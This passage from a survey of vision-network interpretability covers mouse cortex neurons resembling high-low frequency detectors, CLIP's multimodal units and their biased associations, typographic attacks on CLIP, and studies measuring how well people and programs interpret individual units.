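where κ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little extra capacity has the same value for every feature that receives any, so r^(−β)/(1 + s_r) is constant. This gives 1 + s_r = (r₀/r)^β, where r₀ is the rank at which the capacity runs out. Adding up the s_r shows that r₀^β grows in proportion to N, so the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The remaining features share neurons in ways that differ from one network to another, which makes them hard to match.

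An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. The researchers assumed the power law for importance, so the fit to their counts only weakly supports the explanation. The model also predicts that shared neurons become cleaner as networks grow, and there is some evidence for this. The researchers tested several hundred neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They gave GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether those images shared a single visual feature. As network size increased, the proportion of neurons judged to have a single meaning rose among the shared neurons and fell among the rest. These ratings have the usual weakness of judgements based on top images.

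### Mouse visual cortex

*Zoom In* also suggested that artificial networks might predict features not yet found in any brain. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. The essay said that confirming such a prediction would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality.

A possible match came from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, first posted in 2023. They showed mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to an image. They then used feature visualization to generate the image predicted to excite a neuron most, along with 20 others that differed from one another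 as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that predicted response. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

On average, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. Their resemblance to the best image does not fully explain this, because control images that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, produced much weaker responses.

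For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in the same place in every varied image, while the other part contained different patches of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call these neurons bipartite. New images built this way produced 86% of the response to the varied images. Images with shifting texture over the whole receptive field produced only 31%, so the fixed pattern contributes to the response.

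These neurons resemble high-low frequency detectors because their texture and fixed parts usually differ in frequency. In about three-quarters of 1,200 neurons, the texture part had a higher typical frequency than the fixed part, and in about 5% it had a lower one. To test whether this difference helps the neurons find boundaries, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes of different frequencies and angles. For 99% of the neurons, the most effective of these images contained a boundary. The two sides differed in frequency alone for 39% of neurons, in angle alone for 22%, and in both for 38%. By contrast, the classic cells of this area respond to edges made by differences in brightness, as Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, explained in AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies*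 (2026).

However, the researchers ran the striped-bird test on their model, not on the mice. The model predicts real responses well, but it is itself a convolutional network, the kind of system in which Olah's team first found the detectors. The two-part structure has better support, because Ding and colleagues confirmed it in the mice, recovered similar images from a model with a different architecture, and found similar results in electrode recordings.

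The mouse neurons also match the network's detectors less closely than the shared description suggests. The LF-factor in InceptionV1 responds to low frequencies in general, whereas the fixed part of a mouse neuron's receptive field requires a particular pattern. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%. In the other part of the receptive field, a texture taken from a different neuron still produced 74% of the response, which is more like a general response to fine texture. High-low frequency detectors make up 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a, but most of the mouse neurons have the frequency difference to some degree.

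There is also no evidence yet that the mouse brain builds its two-part neurons from separate high-frequency and low-frequency inputs. Ding and colleagues examined the wiring using a dataset that combines recordings of neurons with a map of their connections. They found that neurons tended to respond to a wider variety of images than the neurons that fed into them. But the analysis covered only 19 source neurons and did not separate inputs by frequency, so it can't replace the factorization.

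The researchers have become more cautious about the comparison. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the April 2025 version, suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The 2026 abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that two-part neurons with a frequency difference may be a common feature of both. The comparison was also not fully independent of the earlier work, since *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing its links with neuroscience. A more direct test would be to show mice the drawn images that Olah's team used, with fine texture on one side and coarse on the other, and see whether each neuron responds to a limited range of angles.

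## Which units in CLIP respond to a concept in both pictures and written words?

Sixteen years before a team at OpenAI reported the best-known units in CLIP, neuroscientists reported human cells that behave in much the same way, responding to one person in photographs, drawings and writing. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors in the opposite order, first in a network and then, perhaps, in a brain.

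### Halle Berry in the human brain

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients. They used fine wires on electrodes that surgeons had placed in the patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different views of everything that had produced a response.

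One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone else as Catwoman. Another recording showed responses to the Sydney Opera House, its written name and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient thought the picture showed.

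The researchers recorded from 993 units, each a single cell or a small cluster of cells. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing. Only eight responded both to pictures of a person or object and to the written name.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one cell per concept. Eight of the 51 consistent recordings showed responses to two different subjects. The researchers also showed only about 90 pictures per session. If each cell responded to just one of the thousands of things a person knows, they would hardly ever have found a picture that triggered it.

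### Spider-Man in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described similar units in CLIP's image encoder. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the first one while looking through dataset examples. It is unit 244 in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet. The unit responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, real spiders, spider icons, and images of the word "spider". The team contrasts it with unit 483 of InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

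Unit 244 responds to the word "spider" as pixels in an image, without any input from CLIP's text encoder. To find which words activate a unit most, the team rendered English words as images, ran them through the network and ranked them by activation. The team used these rankings, along with dataset examples and optimized images, to survey the last convolutional layer of four CLIP models, and found multimodal units in all four.

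### Why captions could produce such units

Training on 1,000 object classes does little to make a classifier respond alike to a photograph of Spider-Man and his printed name. But CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and the name "Spider-Man" may appear in the caption of a film still, a comic panel or a poster.

Goh and colleagues approximate CLIP's score for an image and a caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}}\rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

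where x_img lists the activations of the last convolutional layer, x_text is the text side's list for the caption, and W holds learned weights. For a given caption, W x_text is a list with one weight per image unit. If the same unit responds to Spider-Man's photograph, drawing and name, one large weight is enough to match all three with a caption about him. Separate units for the three would work too, so the formula shows why a multimodal unit is useful but not why training must produce one.

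Goh and colleagues argue that models trained on text usually learn features for abstract topics. They reason that when CLIP's text and image sides train together, either the text side loses these features or the image side develops counterparts. An earlier experiment provides some evidence for a link with language in general. CLIP's developers trained a version to predict text instead of matching images with captions, and its features looked similar. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), the survey by Ghiasi and colleagues also found units for death and for music in CLIP, although the images that most activated each unit did not look alike.

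Networks trained without captions could still contain multimodal units, and Goh and colleagues accept that inspectors may have missed some in earlier models. A cleaner test would be to train the same network twice on the same images, once with captions and once with class labels, then search both versions for these units.

### The main families

The team sorted the units by hand, as it had done with InceptionV1's early layers. In a sample of 50, it judged 76% interpretable. These are some of the families:

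| Family | Example | What excites the unit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ | Crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of him, his written name |
| Emotions | Surprise | Shocked faces, even when mostly covered, and slang such as "OMG!" |
| Regions | Northern Hemisphere | Bears, moose, conifer forests, the top third of a world map |
| Colours | Yellow | The colour itself and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
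| Counting | Units 17, 202 and 310 | A certain number of copies of the same person or thing |
| Art styles | Units 75, 587 and 122 | A particular way of drawing, rendering or photographing |
| Spelling | "-ing" | Letter strings close to "-ing", in various sizes and orientations |

Other units respond to brands, religions, holidays, periods of time and fictional worlds. The 2005 study found a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston. The team found no equivalent unit in CLIP, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

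Most of these units also respond, more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A Barack Obama unit responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to breakfast. The curve detectors' weak responses came mostly from imperfect curves, whereas a weak response from the Obama unit may come from a clear picture of someone else.

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units. To see how CLIP represents the others, the team calculated W x_text for sentences such as "I feel jealous" and looked for the few units that best distinguished one emotion from another. Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness, and surprise as celebration plus shock. The team then ran a blank image through the network and artificially raised the activation of the top unit for each emotion. The score for the emotion word went up, which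 shows that these units can influence how well an image matches a caption. The published combinations are tidier than the weights because the team removed units for letter pairs from the lists by hand.

### Case study: Donald Trump

Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a unit in every CLIP model. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, when he was president, and the team suspects that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton unit too.

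The team collected about 650 images from across the unit's activation range and sorted them by hand, using the blind labelling procedure from the curve study. More than 90% of the images that activated the unit over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures and effigies. The unit also responds to his slogans and campaign hats.

The labels show what is in the images that excite the unit, but not how it responds to a particular person. To measure this, the team searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", discarded those without a clear view of the face, and recorded the median activation for each person. The unit responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Since all eleven people were at a microphone, the setting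 is unlikely to explain the difference.

Surprisingly, the four labelled images about Black or gay rights all had strongly negative pre-activations. Four images are too few to support a conclusion, so the team searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took ten top results for each without looking at the activations. These images reliably produced pre-activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. were consistently at −4 or below.

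The name "Trump unit" is accurate at high activations, but over the whole range the unit's output looks more like a measure of how closely an image is associated with Trump in the training data, with his opponents and their causes at the low end. A unit for mental illness has a similar range. Words such as "depression" and "therapy" activate it most, sad faces and drugs less, and many photographs of pets, travel and sport produce negative pre-activations.

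### Case study: East Africa

RN50x4 has three units for parts of Africa. The team chose the one it calls the East Africa unit and labelled more than 400 images, again without seeing the activations.

The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, including maps, television networks and mobile phone companies. Most of the images that produced medium activations showed people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that apparent ethnicity gives weak evidence about region in any picture of a person, while a flag is rare but strong evidence. They had not seen such a clear change between strong and medium activations in any other unit they had studied closely.

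An inspector who looked only at the top images would have missed the response to ethnicity and called the unit a detector of national symbols. Medium activations are far more common than strong ones. If a unit's activations fall off exponentially, as described for the curve unit, about 80% of its output comes from activations below three times its average positive value. Ethnicity may therefore account for more of this unit's output than flags and country names do, although the study doesn't calculate the shares.

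The unit's name is also a problem, because the country name that activates it most strongly is "Ghana", which is in West Africa. The team says it lacked the cultural knowledge to appreciate how the three Africa units differ. Someone from the region might have noticed distinctions that the team missed.

### How many units respond to regions?

To estimate the number of region units, the team made a list of geographic words, including the names of continents, countries, provinces and cities, the adjectives formed from them, and currencies. It then checked the five words that most activated each unit. For 64 units in RN50x4, or 2.5% of the layer, all five words were geographic. In the other CLIP models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

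This count misses units whose top words suggest a place without naming it, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. To include them, the team grouped the units by how many of their top five words were geographic and estimated what fraction of each group was regional. That raised the figure to about 4%, or as much as 8% under a looser definition. The range is wide because many units are only partly regional. For example, a unit for entrepreneurship responds to California on a map, and one for cold responds to the Arctic.

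Maps are a good way to test these names. When the team showed the network an unlabeled world map, many region units responded to the right part of it. The team recommends checking several maps, as well as the names of places in the region, because a unit might respond weakly to a coastline by accident. Units for small areas such as New York may not respond to a world map at all.

The regions that have their own units differ from model to model. Every model has a unit for Australia, but some lack one for the United Kingdom, which then seems to fall under Europe. Only about 4% of RN50x4's region units are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people.

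### Harmful associations

Inspection also revealed associations that could do harm. OpenAI lists several in its announcement of the research: a Middle East unit (1895) associated with terrorism, an immigration unit (395) that responds to Latin America, and a unit (1257) that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Goh and colleagues checked the first of these associations across the whole layer. They made an image of each printed word, recorded the layer's activations, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words to remove what all images of black text on white have in common. They then compared the resulting lists of activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Apart from words containing "terror", the word most similar to "Terrorist" was "Muslims", at 0.52, so the association is not limited to one unit.

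The emotion combinations have similar problems. The units that contribute to "accepted" include one for LGBT symbols, those for "confident" include one for overweight people, and those for "pressured" include one for Asian culture. These weights are more troubling than a unit's top images alone because they show that the network uses these cues to match pictures with descriptions of feelings.

A unit for a sensitive subject isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice. CLIP has a "toxic" unit for hate speech and sexual content, and Goh and colleagues note that it might help the network match a hateful image with a caption that rebuts it. To find out whether any of these units leads to unfair results, someone would have to measure the network's outputs about different groups of people.

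### Changing the answer with a written word

If the same units respond to an object and to its name, writing the name on a picture of something else should change how the network classifies the picture. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the network was learning to read, and he proposed such attacks once the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The team used the units to choose which words to write. For example, the unit that responds to waste containers also responds to "trash" and "garbage", and a finance unit (1330) responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

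The team tested each attack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. A program wrote the text at the same eight places on every image, and a linear classifier trained on RN50x4's activations chose among the ImageNet classes. An attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's top answer to the target class. Without added text, the classifier was right 74.2% of the time.

| Text on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
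|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| `$$$` | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by inspecting units, and "shark" by trying short class names. The first three are better evidence. None of them is the name of its target class, so the network can't simply be matching letters to a label. The unit descriptions also predicted which of 1,000 classes the network's answers would move to, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

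The team selected these attacks because they worked, so the success rates don't show how often a word chosen this way would succeed. The test also doesn't establish that a particular unit was responsible, since many units may respond to "trash". Switching off the waste-container unit and repeating the attack would have tested that unit's role.

Handwritten labels on real objects also often caused the network to misclassify the objects. The team compares this to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. CLIP cannot slow down when a label conflicts with an object, and it made a great many errors on such images.

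A CLIP unit for positivity responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. But Goh and colleagues found no case in which the network connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activates the unit for the corresponding region, whatever the text means.

### What has no unit of its own

CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it can recognize with combinations of units, rather than a separate unit for each person. The units in a combination are often related to the person. For example, the Trump unit helps represent Mike Pence.

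CLIP's recognition of places can be harder to explain in terms of units. Members of the OpenAI team ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify those taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco unit, and attribution didn't break the answer down into sensible parts such as "California" and "city". The team suspects that the information lies in a direction or in some more complicated structure. A list of named units would therefore leave out some things that the network can recognize.

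Goh and colleagues also warn against the term "concept neuron", which neuroscientists use for cells like the Halle Berry one, because it encourages people to read too much into these units. They prefer to think of them as visual topics. A Spider-Man topic covers whatever tends to appear with him, including villains, film posters and ordinary spiders. This fits the unit's behaviour better than "concept", which may suggest that the unit stands only for the character. Some units respond to topics that are only superficially linked, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

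### How close is the match with human cells?

Later recordings have confirmed that some human cells respond to both a picture and a written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that of 314 recordings that showed a response to exactly one picture, 86 also showed a response to the matching written name. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, a cell in the amygdala responded to the smell of a banana as well as to a picture of one and the word "banana". CLIP's image units, however, receive only pixels, so their "modalities" are different kinds of picture.

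It is much easier to test what else excites a unit in CLIP than a cell in the human brain, because a program can test a single unit on millions of images. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) argues that a direct test of whether a human cell responds to a single concept appears impossible, because it would require an enormous number of pictures. Its statistical model suggests that most cells in the medial temporal lobe are almost silent, and that in the hippocampus the responsive population makes up 7% of cells, and each of these responds to about 2.6% of stimuli. At that rate, a cell would respond to 26 of 1,000 familiar subjects. The published examples of human cells may therefore look more specific than they are, because patients have time for so few pictures.

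*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) found that networks trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, predicted patterns of activity in the human hippocampus better than networks trained on only one of them. But brain scans can't pick out single cells, so this supports a similarity between whole patterns of activity and provides little evidence about individual units.

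CLIP's units bear a striking resemblance to the Halle Berry cell in the examples, but the units and concept cells may also serve different purposes. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), describes concept cells as building blocks for memories of particular events and contrasts them with the more distributed and often hierarchical way the cortex stores general knowledge. CLIP has no memory of events, and its units for a hemisphere, a country and a coast look more like a hierarchy of general knowledge.

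### Later work on CLIP's transformers

Most later studies examined the versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer for images, where single neurons seem harder to interpret. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which have almost no direct effect on the final output. Removing them is also uninformative, because many neurons store the same information and later parts of the network make up for the loss.

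The researchers therefore calculated how much each neuron contributes through the later attention steps. Each attention step consists of several parallel parts, called heads. The network reads its answer from an extra list of numbers called the class token. In simplified form, the effect of neuron n on the output for image I is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}(I)\; a_{h,i}(I)\; P\,W_h\,w_n$$

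Here p is the neuron's activation at position i, and a is the share of the information at that position that head h passes to the class token. The other terms don't depend on the image. The neuron writes in the direction w_n, W_h is the transformation the head applies to it, and P converts the result into CLIP's shared space for images and captions. Replacing these contributions with their averages for a whole layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations instead and letting later layers adjust reduced it only to 52.3%.

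Each neuron's effect mattered for less than 2% of images and lay mostly along a single direction. That direction is in the same space as captions, so the researchers could describe it as a sum of phrases. The phrases were often unrelated. One neuron's list included stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and yachts.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to design misleading pictures, a test similar to the typographic attack but with objects in place of words. To get a dog classified as a deer, they looked for words that shared neurons with "deer", had a language model write scenes combining those words with a dog, and gave the scenes to an image generator. CLIP, choosing between the two classes, labeled an average of 22.7 of 100 dog pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the figure was between 5 and 8. Most of the pictures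 failed, but they consistently worked more often than those made with random neurons, which suggests that the descriptions of the neurons are at least partly accurate.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared single neurons with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. They fixed one neuron or direction at a high activation and measured how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. A quarter of the neurons in one layer gave control over about 50 of the words, while a quarter of the directions gave control over about 550. A similar proportion of neurons and directions was steerable, so much of the gap arises because the autoencoder has many more directions than the layer has neurons.

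In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how written words get into CLIP's output. They wrote a wrong label on each image and trained two linear classifiers on the class token at every layer, one to recover the object and one to recover the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the end of that rise, the classifier recovered the word more than 99% of the time.

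The rise came just after a few attention heads that concentrate on text. Hufe and colleagues found these heads by adding text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measuring how much of each head's attention went there. Switching off a set of these heads, at most about a tenth of the total, improved accuracy on mislabelled ImageNet images by up to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by less than one point.

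Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse dictionary of directions for each attention head to see what it represents. In some heads, the images that excited a direction showed the same kind of object, while in others they shared only similar printed text. Five CLIP models averaged 81.5% accuracy on clean images and between 46% and 58% on four sets of images with misleading words. Blocking these text heads from reading the image patches raised the averages on those four sets to between 70% and 82% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

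In these transformers, written words and objects reach the output partly through separate attention heads, and blocking one route leaves the other largely intact. A unit that responds to both could combine two separate detectors, much as InceptionV1's dog-head units combine detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. The Spider-Man unit belongs to a ResNet, which has no attention heads in its convolutional layers, so these studies can't show why it responds to the word. An inspector could look for the answer in the unit's incoming weights. If it combines two detectors, one group of earlier units should respond to the letters and another to the costume, and removing the first group should leave the response to the costume unchanged.

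## How many units can people interpret, and do different people agree?

The people who inspect networks have published only rough counts of the units they understand. In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 units of the first five layers, that is about 850 units, which leaves about 2,150 well-understood units among the other 9,000, or about a quarter. The team started with the early layers and may not have finished studying the rest, so the lower share doesn't show that deeper units are harder to interpret. Olah also said in the talk that no human being yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

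For CLIP, Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 of them interpretable (76%) and three uninterpretable so far (6%). The other nine (18%) were polysemantic, which means that they responded to several unrelated things, though each of these made sense on its own. The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

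$$0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50}} = 0.76 \pm 0.12$$

This gives a range of 64% to 88%, which accounts for chance in which 50 units were sampled but not for the possibility that the judges were too generous. The judges belonged to the team that had discovered and named CLIP's units, and no outsider repeated the exercise. Zhou and colleagues' paid workers were outsiders, but they had to name a theme for every unit they saw.

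### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test with right and wrong answers. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1 and, in most versions, the same number that excite it least. These reference images were either ImageNet photographs or optimized images made with the 2017 method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs excites the unit more, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

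In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimized images. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, 91% to 72%. People who knew about convolutional networks did not perform significantly differently from those who didn't, so later studies could recruit large numbers of laypeople online.

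Publications tend to show the clearest units, so Borowski and colleagues compared units picked for their clarity with units drawn at random. Participants did only slightly better on the picked units, and the difference could be due to chance. Random units may be nearly as clear as the published examples, or the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference between the two groups, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. The researchers chose such extreme photographs to find the best performance people could reach. For some units, they couldn't see how participants had arrived at the right answer.

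An average score also doesn't translate into a number of interpretable units. If every unit were either perfectly clear, scoring 100%, or a complete mystery, scoring 50%, an average of 92% would mean that 84% of units were clear. The 82% that people scored with optimized images would mean that 64% were clear, although the network is the same. Real scores lie at many points in between, and the data don't provide a cutoff for counting a unit as interpretable.

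### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimized images show people what causes a unit to activate, again using InceptionV1. For each trial, they made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered part of each with a plain 90×90-pixel square, about a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. A person who knows what excites the unit should be able to tell which square covers that part of the photograph.

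Fifty online workers took the test with each of five kinds of reference. Workers were right 67% of the time with optimized images, and 66% or 67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot. With no reference images, workers scored 60%, so the references added only about seven percentage points. A simple rule of always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible scored 63%.

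Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the workers' low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher. The test is also coarse. A single square can cover a dog's snout and both eyes, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a unit detects heads or snouts. People did well on a few units and were near chance on most.

The study also measured whether participants agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa:

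$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of trials on which two people give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. With two equally common answers, p_e is 0.5, so agreement on 70% of trials gives a kappa of 0.40, which is about the highest in the study. Two people who are each right on 67% of trials, independently of each other, would agree on 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of them, a kappa of only 0.12. Participants who agree more than that must be reacting to some of the same things, but these needn't have much to do with the unit. Of the simple strategies the researchers tried, keeping visible whatever people tend to look at first best matched participants' choices. Workers who saw only optimized images were relatively inconsistent with one another.

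### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used InceptionV1, so they did not test whether newer and larger networks are easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to one with 89 million. Two of the networks were CLIP models, trained on far more images than the others. The researchers drew units at random and showed each one to 30 people. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 workers, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

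With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%, with few significant differences, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest. There was reason to expect larger networks to do better, since a network with more units has less need to store several things in one unit. Optimized images were less helpful than photographs for every network the researchers tried them on.

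The researchers then tested harder versions of the task on units from a standard ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They kept the same reference images but took the new photographs from less extreme points in each unit's range. In the mildest version, the exciting photograph came from the 99th percentile, so one image in a hundred would excite the unit even more. Even this small change cut scores sharply, and it brought them close to chance when the references were optimized images. Units that were easy with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

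Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people have a rather limited understanding of what units do overall. They checked one alternative explanation, that the less extreme photographs belong to a separate cluster where the unit behaves differently, but found a single smooth distribution of activations. Another possible explanation is that some units detect rare things. If a unit responds to something that appears in one photograph in 200, a photograph at the 99th percentile probably doesn't contain it, and even someone with a perfect description of the unit would have to guess. The result therefore shows that a name derived from the top images is of little use for predicting a unit's activity on ordinary photographs, but it is weaker evidence that the name is wrong.

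### A score without participants

The researchers estimated that testing every unit in InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program. It builds on *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), which had proposed computing what such experiments measure.

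The program takes the same test. It compares each new photograph q with the reference images using DreamSim, a similarity measure f trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Let E⁺ be the K references that excite the unit and E⁻ the K that don't. The program calculates how much more q resembles the exciting ones:

$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r \in E^{+}} f(q,r) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r \in E^{-}} f(q,r)$$

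It then turns the difference between the exciting photograph q⁺ and the other one, q⁻, into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha\,[\Delta(q^{+}) - \Delta(q^{-})]\big)}$$

Suppose the exciting photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the exciting references and 0.3 to the others, while the second photograph has 0.35 and 0.45. The two values of Δ are 0.3 and −0.1, and their difference is 0.4, which favours the right answer. A difference of 0 would give a p of 0.5. The constant α sets how quickly p approaches 1, and the researchers chose it using 5% of the units that people had already been tested on. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

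In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the full version published later in 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel compared these scores with the human participants' scores. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for single units. The single-unit correlation could not have been much higher, because a human score based on 30 answers is uncertain. For a unit with a true score of 80%, the typical error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about seven percentage points. The researchers estimated that, with this much noise, even a perfect prediction would have a correlation of only 0.82.

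They also made predictions about untested units. In each of two networks, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units the program rated easiest and worst on those it rated hardest, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the program can stand in for people on this task.

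With the program, the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score of a network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1, the source of most of what is known about units from manual inspection, had the highest average. The best units were about equally clear in every network. Networks differed mainly in their worst units, and some had a distinct group of units that scored barely above 0.5.

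Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. The researchers saw a similar trade-off when they followed one ResNet-50 through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the images, then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colour (blue makes a fish more likely), and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognize.

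Wider layers had higher scores, as one would expect if units in narrow layers have to combine several functions. With depth, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again near the end. This differs from Olah's figures, which show much better coverage in the early layers. The difference may only reflect where his team spent its time. An image-similarity program may also match two photographs of dogs more easily than two photographs that share a small curve.

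### Does predicting a unit amount to understanding it?

A person can pass the two-photograph test with the wrong idea of what a unit does. Someone who thinks 4b:409 detects snouts and someone who thinks it detects heads will both choose the picture of a dog. The test may also be easy for a unit that responds to several different things. The reference images for 4e:55 would show cats and cars, so a participant shown a new photograph of a car would only have to match it to the cars. Participants could score close to 100% on this unit, even though the inspectors would call it polysemantic.

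People can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test but replaced the most exciting reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what excites it. If people had been relying only on the most exciting images, their scores should have fallen to 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they used the least exciting images to rule out the wrong answer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline. Small differences between networks on this test therefore mean little.

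The success of the automated score also suggests that visual matching may account for much of what participants do. The program has no description of a unit and compares only the overall look of photographs, yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the noise in the human scores allows. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights, which has learned nothing, scored above chance, and the researchers noticed that its units depended heavily on colour.

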